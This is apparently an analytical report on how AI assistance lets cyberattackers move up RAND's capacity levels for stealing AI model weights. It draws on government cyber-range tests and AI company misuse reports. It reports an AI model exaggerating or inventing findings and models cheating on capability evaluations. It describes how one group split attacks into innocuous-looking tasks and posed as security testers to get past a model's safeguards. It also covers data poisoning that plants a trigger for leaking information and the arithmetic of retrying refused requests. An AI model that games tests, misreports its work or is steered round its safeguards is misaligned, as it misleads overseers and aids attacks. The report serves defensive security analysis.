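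Copies of one model have the same training and tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose ten specialists each have a 20 per cent chance of finding a way into a system. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. Now suppose a model has an 80 per cent chance per attempt on a quarter of systems and no chance on the rest. One copy also has a 20 per cent chance on a randomly chosen system, but ten copies have only a 25 per cent chance, because extra attempts don't help with systems whose flaws the model can't find.

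Real copies are probably somewhere in between. They make some random choices, so one may succeed where another fails, and an attacker can give them different instructions or combine models from several developers. Specialists aren't fully independent either, since many took the same courses and use the same tools.

Defenders can also stop many copies at once. If the agents share a commercial account, the provider can close it. If they behave in the same recognisable way on a network, one detection rule may catch every copy. A human team is less uniform, although one member talking to the police can also end the whole operation.

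The OC4 and OC5 teams also combine hacking with other kinds of work. A hundred copies of a model that is good at hacking can do a lot of it, but none of them can enter a building or meet an employee in person. They can, however, work all night and share everything they have learned without a meeting. A count of agents reflects neither these advantages over people nor the missing skills, so human-equivalent hours are a better unit, as long as the analyst also states what kind of work the agents did.

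### The price at which AI buys the next level's labour

Counting AI assistance in human-equivalent hours lets us calculate how cheap AI would have to be for an attacker to match the labour of the next level's reference team. The break-even price per human-equivalent hour is the attacker's whole budget divided by the hours that team works. The table uses the earlier person-month figures, with 168 working hours in a month and 120 in OC2's three weeks.

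| Step | Attacker's whole budget | Labour of the next level's team | Break-even price per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 to OC2 | $1,000 | 120 hours | About $8 |
| OC2 to OC3 | $10,000 | 6,720 hours | About $1.50 |
| OC3 to OC4 | $1 million | 201,600 hours | About $5 |
| OC4 to OC5 | $10 million | 6,048,000 hours | About $1.65 |

These prices cover only labour, not infrastructure, access to the target, legal cover, intercepted communications or secret expertise. An OC3 gang that paid less than $5 an hour could buy as much work as an OC4 team does, but it would still lack government support. The calculation also assumes that the whole budget goes on labour. If half goes on servers and stolen passwords, the break-even price halves.

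The prices alternate between high and low because the budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. The OC3 team has $149 for each hour of its own labour. An OC2 attacker has a hundredth of that team's budget, so AI has to cost a hundredth as much per hour, or about $1.50, for the attacker to match the team's labour. The OC4 team has only about $50 an hour, but an OC3 attacker has a tenth of its budget, so AI can cost $5 an hour. The low OC4 budget may be a product of rounding, and it makes some difference to the result. With $30 million instead of $10 million, OC4 attackers could match OC5's labour at about $5 an hour.

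Some of the break-even prices also depend on the durations assumed for "several months" and "years". The price from OC2 to OC3 is about $2 if "several months" means three and about $1 if it means six. The price from OC4 to OC5 is $2.50 if "years" means two and $1 if it means five. The price from OC3 to OC4 doesn't require a guess about duration, because an OC4 operation lasts one year, but it rises to about $15 if the 100 specialists spend only a third of their time on the operation.

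Failed work makes AI more expensive than its listed price. If an agent completes half its tasks and the rest of its work is useless, each useful hour costs twice as much. The OC2 attacker could then pay at most about 75 cents for each hour of work attempted.

Supervision may be a bigger obstacle than money. Only 14 agents, running day and night at human speed, could do 6,720 hours of work in three weeks. But the attacker has just 120 working hours to direct them and check the results, or about one minute per hour of the agents' work. An OC3 team that bought OC4's labour would have two minutes per hour. The break-even price is therefore of little use unless the agents can work mostly unsupervised.

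An attacker can move up a level while AI labour still costs far more than the break-even price. Suppose three times the labour of the OC2 professional clearly exceeds OC2. The attacker already works 120 hours and needs 240 more, which the $10,000 budget covers if AI labour costs no more than about $42 an hour. Compared with a team without AI, the attacker enters OC3 at that price and matches the labour of the strongest OC3 team at $1.50 an hour. Whether AI can do the work at such prices depends on the task, so measured costs are more useful than a single price for AI labour when assessing a particular boundary.

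None of this applies if the reference teams also have AI. The OC3 team can then buy AI at the same price and has a hundred times as much money to spend on it.

### SaferAI's estimates of who gains

SaferAI, a research organisation, has tried to estimate how much AI helps attackers at different OC levels. Murray published the results in December 2025 with co-authors including the lead author of RAND's 2026 report. They modelled nine kinds of attack: phishing at OC1, two kinds of data theft at OC2, two ransomware attacks and one that overloads websites at OC3, two attacks on infrastructure at OC4, and espionage at OC5. None involves stealing model weights.

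Each model estimates the harm from one kind of attack in dollars per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, so small gains compound quickly. If AI raises the chance at each of five steps from 50 to 60 per cent, the chance of completing all five rises from 3 to 8 per cent.

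Murray and colleagues compared attackers with and without AI at the same OC level. For example, they defined an OC3 attacker as one who carries out operations no higher than OC3, and kept that label after adding AI. This is close to the resource count, in which AI makes each level more dangerous but does not move attackers to a higher one. A large gain for OC1 phishers therefore does not show whether they have reached OC2.

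To estimate the effect of AI, the team asked experts how each number in a model would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. The tasks came from Cybench and from BountyBench, a collection of 40 real software flaws. For ransomware attacks on small companies, the team used a Delphi study, in which experts make separate estimates, discuss them and then estimate again. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts it approached agreed to take part. Each had to make 50 estimates per round for this scenario, so for the other scenarios the team instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists.

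The best AI of October 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for phishing by OC1 attackers, but neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more. Expected harm rose further with a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

The team chose only scenarios in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so seven out of nine is not an estimate of the share of all cyberattacks that AI makes worse.

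The two exceptions were espionage at OC5 and ransomware attacks on large companies at OC3, where expected harm fell in the models. According to the simulated experts, current AI might mislead or hinder attackers. But Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts' ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the estimates without AI, which lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same. For quantities such as damage, the team calculated the mean as (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6. With a best guess of $5 million and a range of $1 million to $100 million, the mean is about $20 million. With a range of $2 million to $10 million, it is only $5.3 million. The apparent fall at OC5 may therefore come largely from how the simulated experts express uncertainty.

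The simulated experts may also have underestimated the increases elsewhere. In the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but their figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. The human experts estimated much larger increases in total harm, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. It is unclear which group is more accurate, because no data directly link a score on these benchmarks to success in real attacks.

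The lack of a pattern across levels is also only weak evidence that AI helps all attackers about equally. OC1 and OC5 have only one scenario each, and the kind of attack changes with the level. Phishers may have gained most because they are amateurs, or because AI is good at writing emails. A study would need to compare the same attack at several levels to separate these explanations. Even the phishing result is uncertain, because neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so the estimators had to extrapolate from hacking tasks.

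Two pairs of scenarios come closer to testing whether AI moves attackers up a level, because each pair has the same attackers and methods but targets of different sizes. In the ransomware pair, there was no clear sign in the models that AI would lead OC3 attackers to take on larger companies. In the infrastructure pair, more OC4 attackers went after large facilities as AI improved, but successful attacks on large facilities rose less than those on small ones.

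Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities and that defenders don't improve their defences in response. Both assumptions raise the estimates. They advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. The results for the best available AI are also a year old, and such results become outdated quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, solved about 20 per cent of Cybench's tasks, well under half the share that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved by October.

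## The boundaries from OC1 to OC3 under AI assistance

None of the reference operations for OC1, OC2 and OC3 has a government's help or starts with access to the target. An attacker therefore mainly needs more skill, working time and tools to move up from OC1 or OC2. AI could supply much of this, depending on what current models can do on their own and how much a successful attack costs.

### A simulated attack on a company network

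Some of the most detailed public evidence comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack on it has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

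AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers ten attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, each with a limit of 100 million tokens. It was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of the same model. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in three. The newer checkpoint also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. With so few attempts, the rise from three successes to six could partly be luck.

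The range leaves out two difficult parts of a real attack. Each model starts with access to the network, which attackers at OC1 to OC3 would first have to obtain. The network also has no defenders, and setting off alarms carries no penalty.

AISI also gives models shorter, self-contained tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in one system. It grades the tasks by how much experience a person would need to complete them, usually ten years or more for the top grade. No model could complete a top-grade task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at tasks of that grade 73 per cent of the time.

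### The price of a success

AISI doesn't say how much the Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 runs cost, but its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a run of 100 million tokens at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. An attacker also pays for failed runs, so the security company Irregular proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed, as AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains.

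The table shows this measure for The Last Ones. The first two rows use an assumed cost per run for Mythos Preview equal to that of Opus 4.6, and the last two use five times that cost. The final column is the cost per success divided by AISI's estimate of 20 human hours.

| Assumed cost per run | Successes in ten runs | Cost per success | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $85 | 3 | $283 | $14 |
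| $85 | 6 | $142 | $7 |
| $425 | 3 | $1,417 | $71 |
| $425 | 6 | $708 | $35 |

An OC1 attacker could afford to match the OC2 professional's labour at about $8 an hour, and only the price in the second row is that low. An OC2 attacker could match the labour of a full OC3 team at $1.50 an hour, but none of the prices is close to that. To enter OC3, however, an OC2 attacker needs only about three times the lone professional's labour, which the budget covers at $42 an hour or less. Three of the four prices are low enough.

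AI labour looks much cheaper on the self-contained tasks. AISI's set includes six that would take an expert at least eight hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. At the Opus 4.6 rate, that would cost about $2, or at most 27 cents per human-equivalent hour. Even at five times that rate, an hour would cost at most $1.33, which is below the OC2 attacker's break-even price. However, six tasks are a small sample, and AISI had timed few people on them. Each task also contains a weakness to find, whereas a real attacker can spend days on a system that has none.

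Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cost even less. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A full range run with V4-Pro cost an estimated $1.19. At that price, a model that succeeded in six of ten runs would provide labour for about 10 cents an hour. But V4-Pro itself made less progress on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from seven months earlier. An OC2 attacker who relies on open models is therefore limited more by the models' capabilities than by their price.

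### From the amateur to the lone professional

AI can supply much of the skill that separates an OC2 professional from an amateur, as AISI's results on expert tasks suggest. It can also do weeks of work in the amateur's few days. It doesn't supply the professional's personal infrastructure, but the amateur can buy most of that cheaply.

An amateur may still lack the judgement to use the model well. AISI's specialists set up the range, gave the model a goal and connected it to the network. An amateur would have to choose a target, get into its network and notice when the model was on the wrong track. Judgement also affects cost. AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success falls at first as a run's token limit rises, because the model has time to solve harder tasks. It then rises because the extra tokens go to runs that have already failed. An amateur may spend more on these runs than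 a professional who can recognise and stop them.

RAND's expert scores give a rough idea of how much this help could matter. They imply that an amateur has an 8 to 24 per cent chance of deceiving an employee and then widening the access gained. The second step alone has a 20 to 40 per cent chance. If a model did that step as reliably as the newer Mythos checkpoint finished AISI's cyber range, the combined chance would be 24 to 36 per cent, which falls within the 24 to 48 per cent for an OC2 professional. This estimate may be too high, because RAND's scores assume a company with basic protection, while AISI's network has no defenders. On the other hand, finishing the cyber range requires a full takeover, which is harder than widening access.

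An operation's level can depend on which reading is used. In a hypothetical case, a hobbyist with four days and $1,000 tricks an employee into giving up a login, then lets an AI model take over the network. The operation is OC1 under the actor reading because the attacker is a hobbyist, and OC1 under the resource reading because the time and money are within OC1's limits. But if the AI-assisted hobbyist is compared with people working without AI, the operation is OC2, because the hobbyist is clearly more capable than the OC1 amateur and roughly comparable to the OC2 professional.

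AI help with the email alone would not necessarily change the hobbyist's level. Murray and colleagues mention low-skilled attackers who use AI to write more convincing phishing messages. By RAND's scores, amateurs are already fairly good at deceiving employees, so a better email could make this hobbyist a more successful OC1 attacker without providing a professional's other abilities.

### What it costs to find a software flaw

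Every attack vector that first becomes available at OC2 depends on unknown flaws or compromised supplies, so an AI system that finds flaws cheaply would greatly narrow the gap between OC1 and OC2. It would also narrow the gap between OC2 and OC3, because OC3 teams are much better than lone OC2 professionals at finding zero-days.

In a July 2026 case study, AISI reports the cost of one such search. Over two weeks, its engineering, security and cyber teams used several leading models to look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of AISI's own research platform. They found a real attack path, open to an ordinary user, for under £150 (roughly $200) in tokens. The whole project cost under £1,000 (about $1,300), which almost certainly excludes the three teams' wages.

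The $200 search fits easily within the OC1 budget of $1,000. The whole project would cost slightly more than that, but only about an eighth of the OC2 budget and about a thousandth of the OC3 budget. An attacker would find it harder to match AISI's specialists, who knew the platform and had to use their own judgement to sort the models' reports. A configuration mistake in one organisation's system is also worth less than a zero-day in a product that thousands of companies use.

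Through Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software, Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected companies and offered up to $100 million in credits for using it, a hundred times the OC3 budget. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the number of serious flaws published by 21 notable organisations was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. Nobody has matched the spending to the flaws, so these figures don't give a price per flaw. As Epoch AI points out, they also don't show how much better the new model is, because earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

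A test on curl, a widely used open-source library, supports that doubt. Its maintainers had reportedly already checked the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one more flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model's clearest advance is in exploiting flaws that somebody has already found. The model also seems to produce fewer false alarms than earlier models, partly because it can test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it. That would help a lone attacker a lot, since one person has little time to check the work of many agents.

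A newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, has done better on real products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that it solved 86 of 226 challenges using current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found several zero-days, including one that lets an attacker with network access run commands on a server with a widely used database. Irregular says Astra's successful runs were substantially cheaper than Sol's, assuming the same price per token, but gives no dollar figure.

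Astra's 38 per cent result doesn't translate directly into a RAND score, because some of Irregular's challenges could be solved with known flaws and breaking into one product is only a step towards breaking into a company. One of Astra's zero-days, in a browser, worked only because the testers had turned off a layer of protection that ordinary users have. Still, a lone attacker with a model this capable could plausibly find zero-days more often than the 20 to 40 per cent experts estimated for OC2 in 2024.

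### From one professional to a team of ten

OC3 adds more kinds of resources than OC2 does, and AI supplies them unevenly.

| What the OC3 team has | What AI supplies to one OC2 attacker | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ten professionals | Many hours of software work | Varied experience, and people to check the results |
| Several months | Faster work | Time to wait, stay hidden and build trust |
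| Major infrastructure | Help with writing tools and setting up servers | Servers and footholds from earlier operations |
| $1 million | Cheaper labour | Money for bribes, stolen logins and zero-days |
| Contact with employees | Messages and research on possible targets | A credible person to offer a bribe or make a threat |
| Physical presence | Planning | Someone at the site |

AI can give the OC2 attacker a great deal of extra capacity in software work. At $142 per success, the $10,000 budget pays for about 70 attacks the size of The Last Ones, equivalent to 1,400 hours of expert work. Adding the attacker's own 120 hours brings the total to about 1,520 hours, which is nearly 13 times the labour of the lone professional but less than a quarter of the OC3 team's 6,720 hours. Compared with teams that don't use AI, the attacker would enter OC3 but fall well short of its strongest teams.

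At five times the price, the same budget would pay for 14 successful attacks. The attacker would have 400 hours in total, a little over three times the labour of the lone professional. This would still be just enough to enter OC3.

Those hours would all be for software work, which is the main requirement for only about half of the vectors that become feasible at OC3. They would help little with bribery and extortion, where OC3's advantage over OC2 is largest. A model could help to identify an employee with debts, but an attacker who has spent the $10,000 on AI has no money left for a bribe.

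An attacker with AI can therefore be OC3 in some respects and OC2 in others. The OC3 label is reasonable when the target company's weakest point is its software, but if the company has well-maintained software and a few unhappy employees, the same attacker is not much more dangerous than any other lone professional.

### Restricted models and defended networks

Attackers may not be able to use the strongest models as freely as AISI did. Mythos Preview went only to selected organisations. In another cyber test, with seven models and 122 runs, AISI used versions without the providers' cyber classifiers, according to its incident report. These filters detect and block dangerous requests in the public versions.

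A model's own refusals are another obstacle. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each request independently had an 8.5 per cent chance of being answered, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. But an attack rarely needs only one answer. If it needed five and the attacker had one try at each, the chance of getting all five would be less than one in 200,000. An attacker could try each request many times, but OpenAI makes the model refuse more requests from accounts it considers high-risk and monitors more of their activity for abuse.

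These safeguards don't apply to open models. AISI tested two recent ones and found that refusals hardly hindered its work. The better of them, GLM-5.2, was about as good on short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it matched a model nearly seven months older, keeping pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalling. If the gap stayed at four to seven months, an open model as capable as the April version of Mythos Preview would arrive between August and November 2026. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps. AISI and its US counterpart later found that another open model, Kimi K3, was still behind the leading US closed models.

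Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also expects access to AI to favour stronger attackers. Its assessment of the period up to 2027 judges that only highly capable states can make full use of AI in the near term, and that most other groups will adapt commercial and open models. This suggests that AI will help attackers at OC1 to OC3, but mostly through tools that defenders can also obtain.

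Failed attempts matter more in a defended network than on AISI's range. At $85 per run, an attacker with $1,000 can afford 11 runs. If each run had an independent 30 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 98 per cent. But if the company notices the first failure and shuts the attacker out, the chance is 30 per cent. In April, AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response to attacks, but it does not appear to have announced any results from them by late October.

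Irregular's tests are a little more informative about defences. Astra succeeded in 52 per cent of attempts at tasks about evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 per cent, although it improved on Sol's other scores. Neither model solved any of the challenges in the hardest group, and Astra had no success against fully hardened targets. An OC2 attacker with such a model is probably a serious threat to an average company, but the results give much less reason to expect a breach at a company that meets RAND's SL3 benchmark.

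Some scores may also overstate what the models can do. In July, AISI reported that models cheated in all its cyber capability evaluations. If a model gets the right answer by exploiting a fault in the test, its success is weak evidence of how it would do against a real company.

### Internal AI tools and the insider half of OC3

AI can't give an outsider the authorised access that puts an insider at OC3. It can help the outsider deceive or recruit someone who has it, but the company's own AI tools may be a more direct route.

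Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that coding assistants and systems for automating research may reveal restricted information to employees without permission to see it. The risk arises when the tool has wider access than its user. Suppose a company lets its coding assistant read every project so that it can give better answers. An engineer with access to only one project asks about an error, and the assistant replies with details from another. The engineer hasn't broken into anything and may not realise that the information is restricted.

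Such leaks mainly threaten training methods and design know-how, but an assistant could also help someone steal weights by revealing where a company keeps copies, how its access controls work or which colleagues hold the encryption keys.

A company that uses these tools therefore can't judge insiders by their own permissions alone. If the junior engineer can get much of a senior researcher's information by asking an assistant, the engineer arguably has the "significant access" that the insider clause requires. The number of OC3 insiders could then rise from a few dozen researchers to everyone who uses the tool.

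An outsider with a stolen login could benefit in the same way. If the login gives access to an assistant that can search the company's code and documents, even an amateur no longer needs the skill to explore an unfamiliar network. The outsider may then learn as much as an insider, though they still wouldn't count as one under the definition.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a second risk, in which an attacker plants data that a company later uses for training. The resulting model could collect restricted information or send it out when it encounters a particular trigger. Security staff at leading AI companies told the team that both risks were a growing concern. A company can reduce the first risk by giving an assistant only its user's permissions, though this makes its answers less helpful. That would not stop a model with a hidden trigger from misusing the access it still has.

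## The boundaries from OC3 to OC5 under AI assistance

An OC4 team has ten times as many people as an OC3 team, as well as skills beyond hacking and a government's help. AI can replace part of the labour, but it does much less to replace the other skills or the government's help.

### What a criminal group can buy

AISI's tests imply prices of $7 to $71 per human-equivalent hour. An OC3 gang that spent its whole $1 million at those prices would have between 10 and 74 per cent of the OC4 team's 201,600 hours, including its own work. Matching only the team's hackers would take fewer hours. RAND doesn't say how the 100 people divide between professions, but if 40 of them work on computers, the gang could match their hours at a price of about $13.50 per hour.

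OC4 attackers also have many more zero-days, and AI may narrow that gap too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates. The group had AI agents search the software of network equipment for flaws around the clock, and one search produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. At that rate, a group would have about 150 after a year. If a third were real, it would have about 50, which Nevo thinks is enough to make stacked defences much less useful. However, many of those flaws might be in products that a particular AI company doesn't use.

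AI helps less with the rest of what OC4 adds. Seven of the eight attack vectors that become available at that level need more than software skill. A model could write a planted job candidate's application and help with a remote interview, but the candidate would still have to do the job without raising suspicion.

Only a government can provide legal cover, but other groups can more easily imitate a state's interception of communications on a small scale. Anthropic reports that a Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and redirected guests' traffic to its own servers. Criminals with the same skills could do this without a state's help, but they would reach only guests at those hotels.

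### A group that is partly OC4

Suppose a criminal group matches OC4 in software attacks and is no better than OC3 at anything else. The scale is cumulative, but that doesn't settle which level the group belongs in.

The wording of the definitions favours placing a group in the lower part of OC4 if it is far better at software attacks than the OC3 reference team and equal in other respects. The OC3 team consists entirely of information security professionals, so such a group clearly exceeds it, but the group is still less capable than the OC4 reference team.

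If this group is labelled OC4, a company preparing for it would pay for protection against planted employees and armed break-ins, which the group is hardly more able to attempt than any other gang. But the OC3 label could leave the company with only two independent layers of security against a group that has dozens of zero-days. "OC4 in software, OC3 otherwise" is more useful than either label because it shows the company which SL4 measures it needs most.

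The effect of the extra software ability depends on the route to the weights. If a route has three software steps and AI raises the chance of success at each from 50 to 80 per cent, the chance of completing all three rises from 13 to 51 per cent. If one of the three steps is physical and has a 10 per cent chance of success with or without AI, the chance of completing the route rises only from 2.5 to 6.4 per cent. A company can therefore limit the threat from such a group by ensuring that no route to the weights consists of software steps alone.

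### GTG-1002, an espionage campaign run largely by AI

The best-known public account of a state-linked attack of this kind is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, the company detected a campaign against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002.

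The operators built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The framework split each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude, so that each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also claimed to work for security firms testing defences. Claude then mapped networks, found flaws, wrote attack code, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from exploration to attack.

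Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the results. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying and analysing a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes supervising. That is about two or three minutes of supervision per hour of Claude's work. An OC3 team that bought AI labour equal to an OC4 team's could spare close to that much, so a lack of supervisors may not stop it from using that labour.

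Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means three to five, the success rate was 10 to 17 per cent. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

Critics objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as the addresses of the attackers' computers. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that other organisations can use these traces to find out whether the same attackers have targeted them. Without the traces, outsiders had little way to check Anthropic's account. One security consultant called the report "90% Flex 10% Value", according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*.

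Other researchers doubted that AI could have done so much. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports that they had found agents could not yet carry out tasks with many steps without human input. That objection is weaker now that models have taken over AISI's simulated company network on their own. The same article quotes security researcher Kevin Beaumont as saying that the attackers "aren't inventing something new". Anthropic's account supports this, because the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry responded that China does not support hacking.

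The figure of 80 to 90 per cent may also be too high, because Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude. It would have missed people attacking networks by hand or building tools elsewhere. If that unseen human work equalled everything Anthropic saw, the AI's share would be 40 to 45 per cent.

GTG-1002 is OC4 on the actor reading, because the OC4 definition includes state-sponsored groups. The resource reading is harder to apply, because Anthropic gives no staff number or budget. If ten operators supplied the 10 to 20 per cent of the effort that Anthropic attributes to people, the whole campaign took as much effort as 50 to 100 people would supply, which approaches an OC4 team. But the staff figure would still be ten, which is OC3, and the effort spent on each of the 30 targets would equal that of only two or three people.

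On the comparison reading, OC3 best fits the attack on each target. Ten experienced professionals with several months to spend on one company could probably do at least as well with the same open-source tools. Anthropic found signs that the group had handed its access to other teams for longer operations, so after the first intrusion, a victim that those teams singled out might face an OC4 operation.

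### Evidence from 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers more state-linked activity, and this time it includes indicators of compromise for several cases. GTG-20006, the Russian group, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic considers its attribution consistent with public reports linking the operators to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the group behind the SolarWinds hack. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer detected it. Microsoft had published its own report on the hotel Wi-Fi method in July, which supports part of Anthropic's account.

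The same report describes a lone French-speaking hacktivist, GTG-50029, who targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and other organisations and got into at least 14. The hacktivist used stolen access keys for the month-long campaign, so someone else paid for the AI. This 33 per cent success rate is higher than that of GTG-1002, a state-sponsored group, but many of the hacktivist's targets were probably easier to break into, so the higher rate isn't evidence that the hacktivist was more capable.

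The table places these campaigns on the scale. The levels are judgements, since Anthropic doesn't use RAND's levels or give budgets.

| Campaign | Actor reading | Resource reading | Comparison reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002: state-sponsored group, about 30 targets | OC4 | OC3 if it had about ten operators | OC3 for each target |
| GTG-20006: state-linked group, more than 20 targets | OC4 | Unknown | At least OC3; OC4 if it used state resources |
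| GTG-10007: students and others, about 50 targets | Unclear | OC3 if the team was small | OC3; lower OC4 with a large stock of zero-days |
| GTG-50029: one hacktivist, 42 targets | OC1 or OC2 | OC2 | OC2 or OC3 |

Anthropic concludes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state operations and individuals, and that they now differ mainly in what they want. This contradicts the conventional view, found in the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity*, that criminals have fewer resources than states and are less likely to use novel methods.

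By Anthropic's own account, none of the cyber operations in its cases depended on an entirely new technique. The cases support the narrower claim that one person can now do much of the ordinary hacking that used to take a team. This matters most at the boundaries up to OC4. The cases provide little evidence about OC5, because a government running one of its most important operations has good reason to avoid a commercial service whose owner watches for misuse. Anthropic would probably never see such an operation.

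The length of the operations also matters. In GTG-1002, Claude kept track of its work over several days, whereas an OC4 operation lasts a year. Hodgson, Horton and Malone wrote in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (2025) that the precise capabilities and timing of AI-run operations were unknown, but that governments should expect attackers to use them. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) estimates that, if past progress continues, AI could automate months-long campaigns within a matter of years. Until then, an attacker with AI would still need people to sustain a long operation.

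### Priority and frequency

OC5 has more people and money than OC4, but its title also refers to "top-priority" operations. One reading, from a 2024 online discussion, is that this is a rank, so OC5 would mean roughly the three cyberattacks that a leading state prioritises most in a given year.

Rank and capability match as long as a state can afford a thousand specialists for only a few targets, but they stop matching if skilled labour becomes cheap. Suppose a state has $5 billion, enough for five operations at the full OC5 budget of $1 billion, and spends 70 per cent of it on skilled labour. If AI makes that labour ten times cheaper, each operation costs $370 million and the same money pays for 13. All 13 are equally strong, so they are all OC5 on the comparison reading, but most are only OC4 if OC5 is a rank.

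The level is again better read as a comparison rather than a rank. The "handful" of top operations appears in the sentence of examples, and a company's defences have to withstand an attack of a certain strength wherever the company ranks on a state's list of targets. Rank can also exaggerate a threat. If a leading state's first priority were a poorly defended company, 20 people might be enough, and their operation would not be comparable to one with a thousand specialists working for years.

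Even free labour would allow only 16 such operations in the example above, because each would still need $300 million for other things, such as equipment and human sources. RAND describes operations at this level as risky as well as expensive, and AI doesn't reduce the diplomatic consequences of getting caught. But it may help a state find new zero-days quickly, so that the state loses less when a victim discovers the ones it has used.

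Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, lists three obstacles that have kept states from using cyberattacks for broad strategic effect: they can't confidently predict the results, must work through complex rules on classified information, and struggle to assemble enough experts. AI labour most directly affects the shortage of experts. That shortage may matter even more for stealing weights, since the result of copying a file is easier to predict than the result of attacking a power grid.

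AI assistance could also make the OC4 figure of more than 100 operations a year less informative. If a state could run 1,000, the figure would still be correct, but a company would have to expect more attempts. If each OC4 operation had a 2 per cent chance of getting past a company's defences, the chance of at least one success would rise from 2 per cent with one attempt to 18 per cent with ten independent attempts. SL4 could therefore still be likely to stop each operation but protect the company less well over a year.

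Anthropic expects something similar for attackers in general. It argues that AI reduces the resources an attack requires without much changing what the attacker gains, so targets that used to be barely worth the effort become attractive. This could be the most important change for an AI company that was never among a state's top five targets.

### Restricted models and expertise "years ahead"

Members of an OC5 team have expertise "years ahead of the (public) state of the art". Until recently, this required secret knowledge and tools, such as the NSA's early understanding of differential cryptanalysis. AI companies now withhold some of their models' abilities from the public, so a company or its chosen partners can also be ahead.

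GPT-6 Astra is the clearest example. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that the model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability under the company's safety policy. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer running it. OpenAI planned to release the model widely but initially limit advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get full access.

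These partners are probably only months ahead of the public, while the definition requires a lead of years. If open models stay four to seven months behind the best closed ones, as in AISI's tests, then in 2027 anyone will be able to download a model comparable to Astra. A lead of several months can still matter a great deal when models improve quickly.

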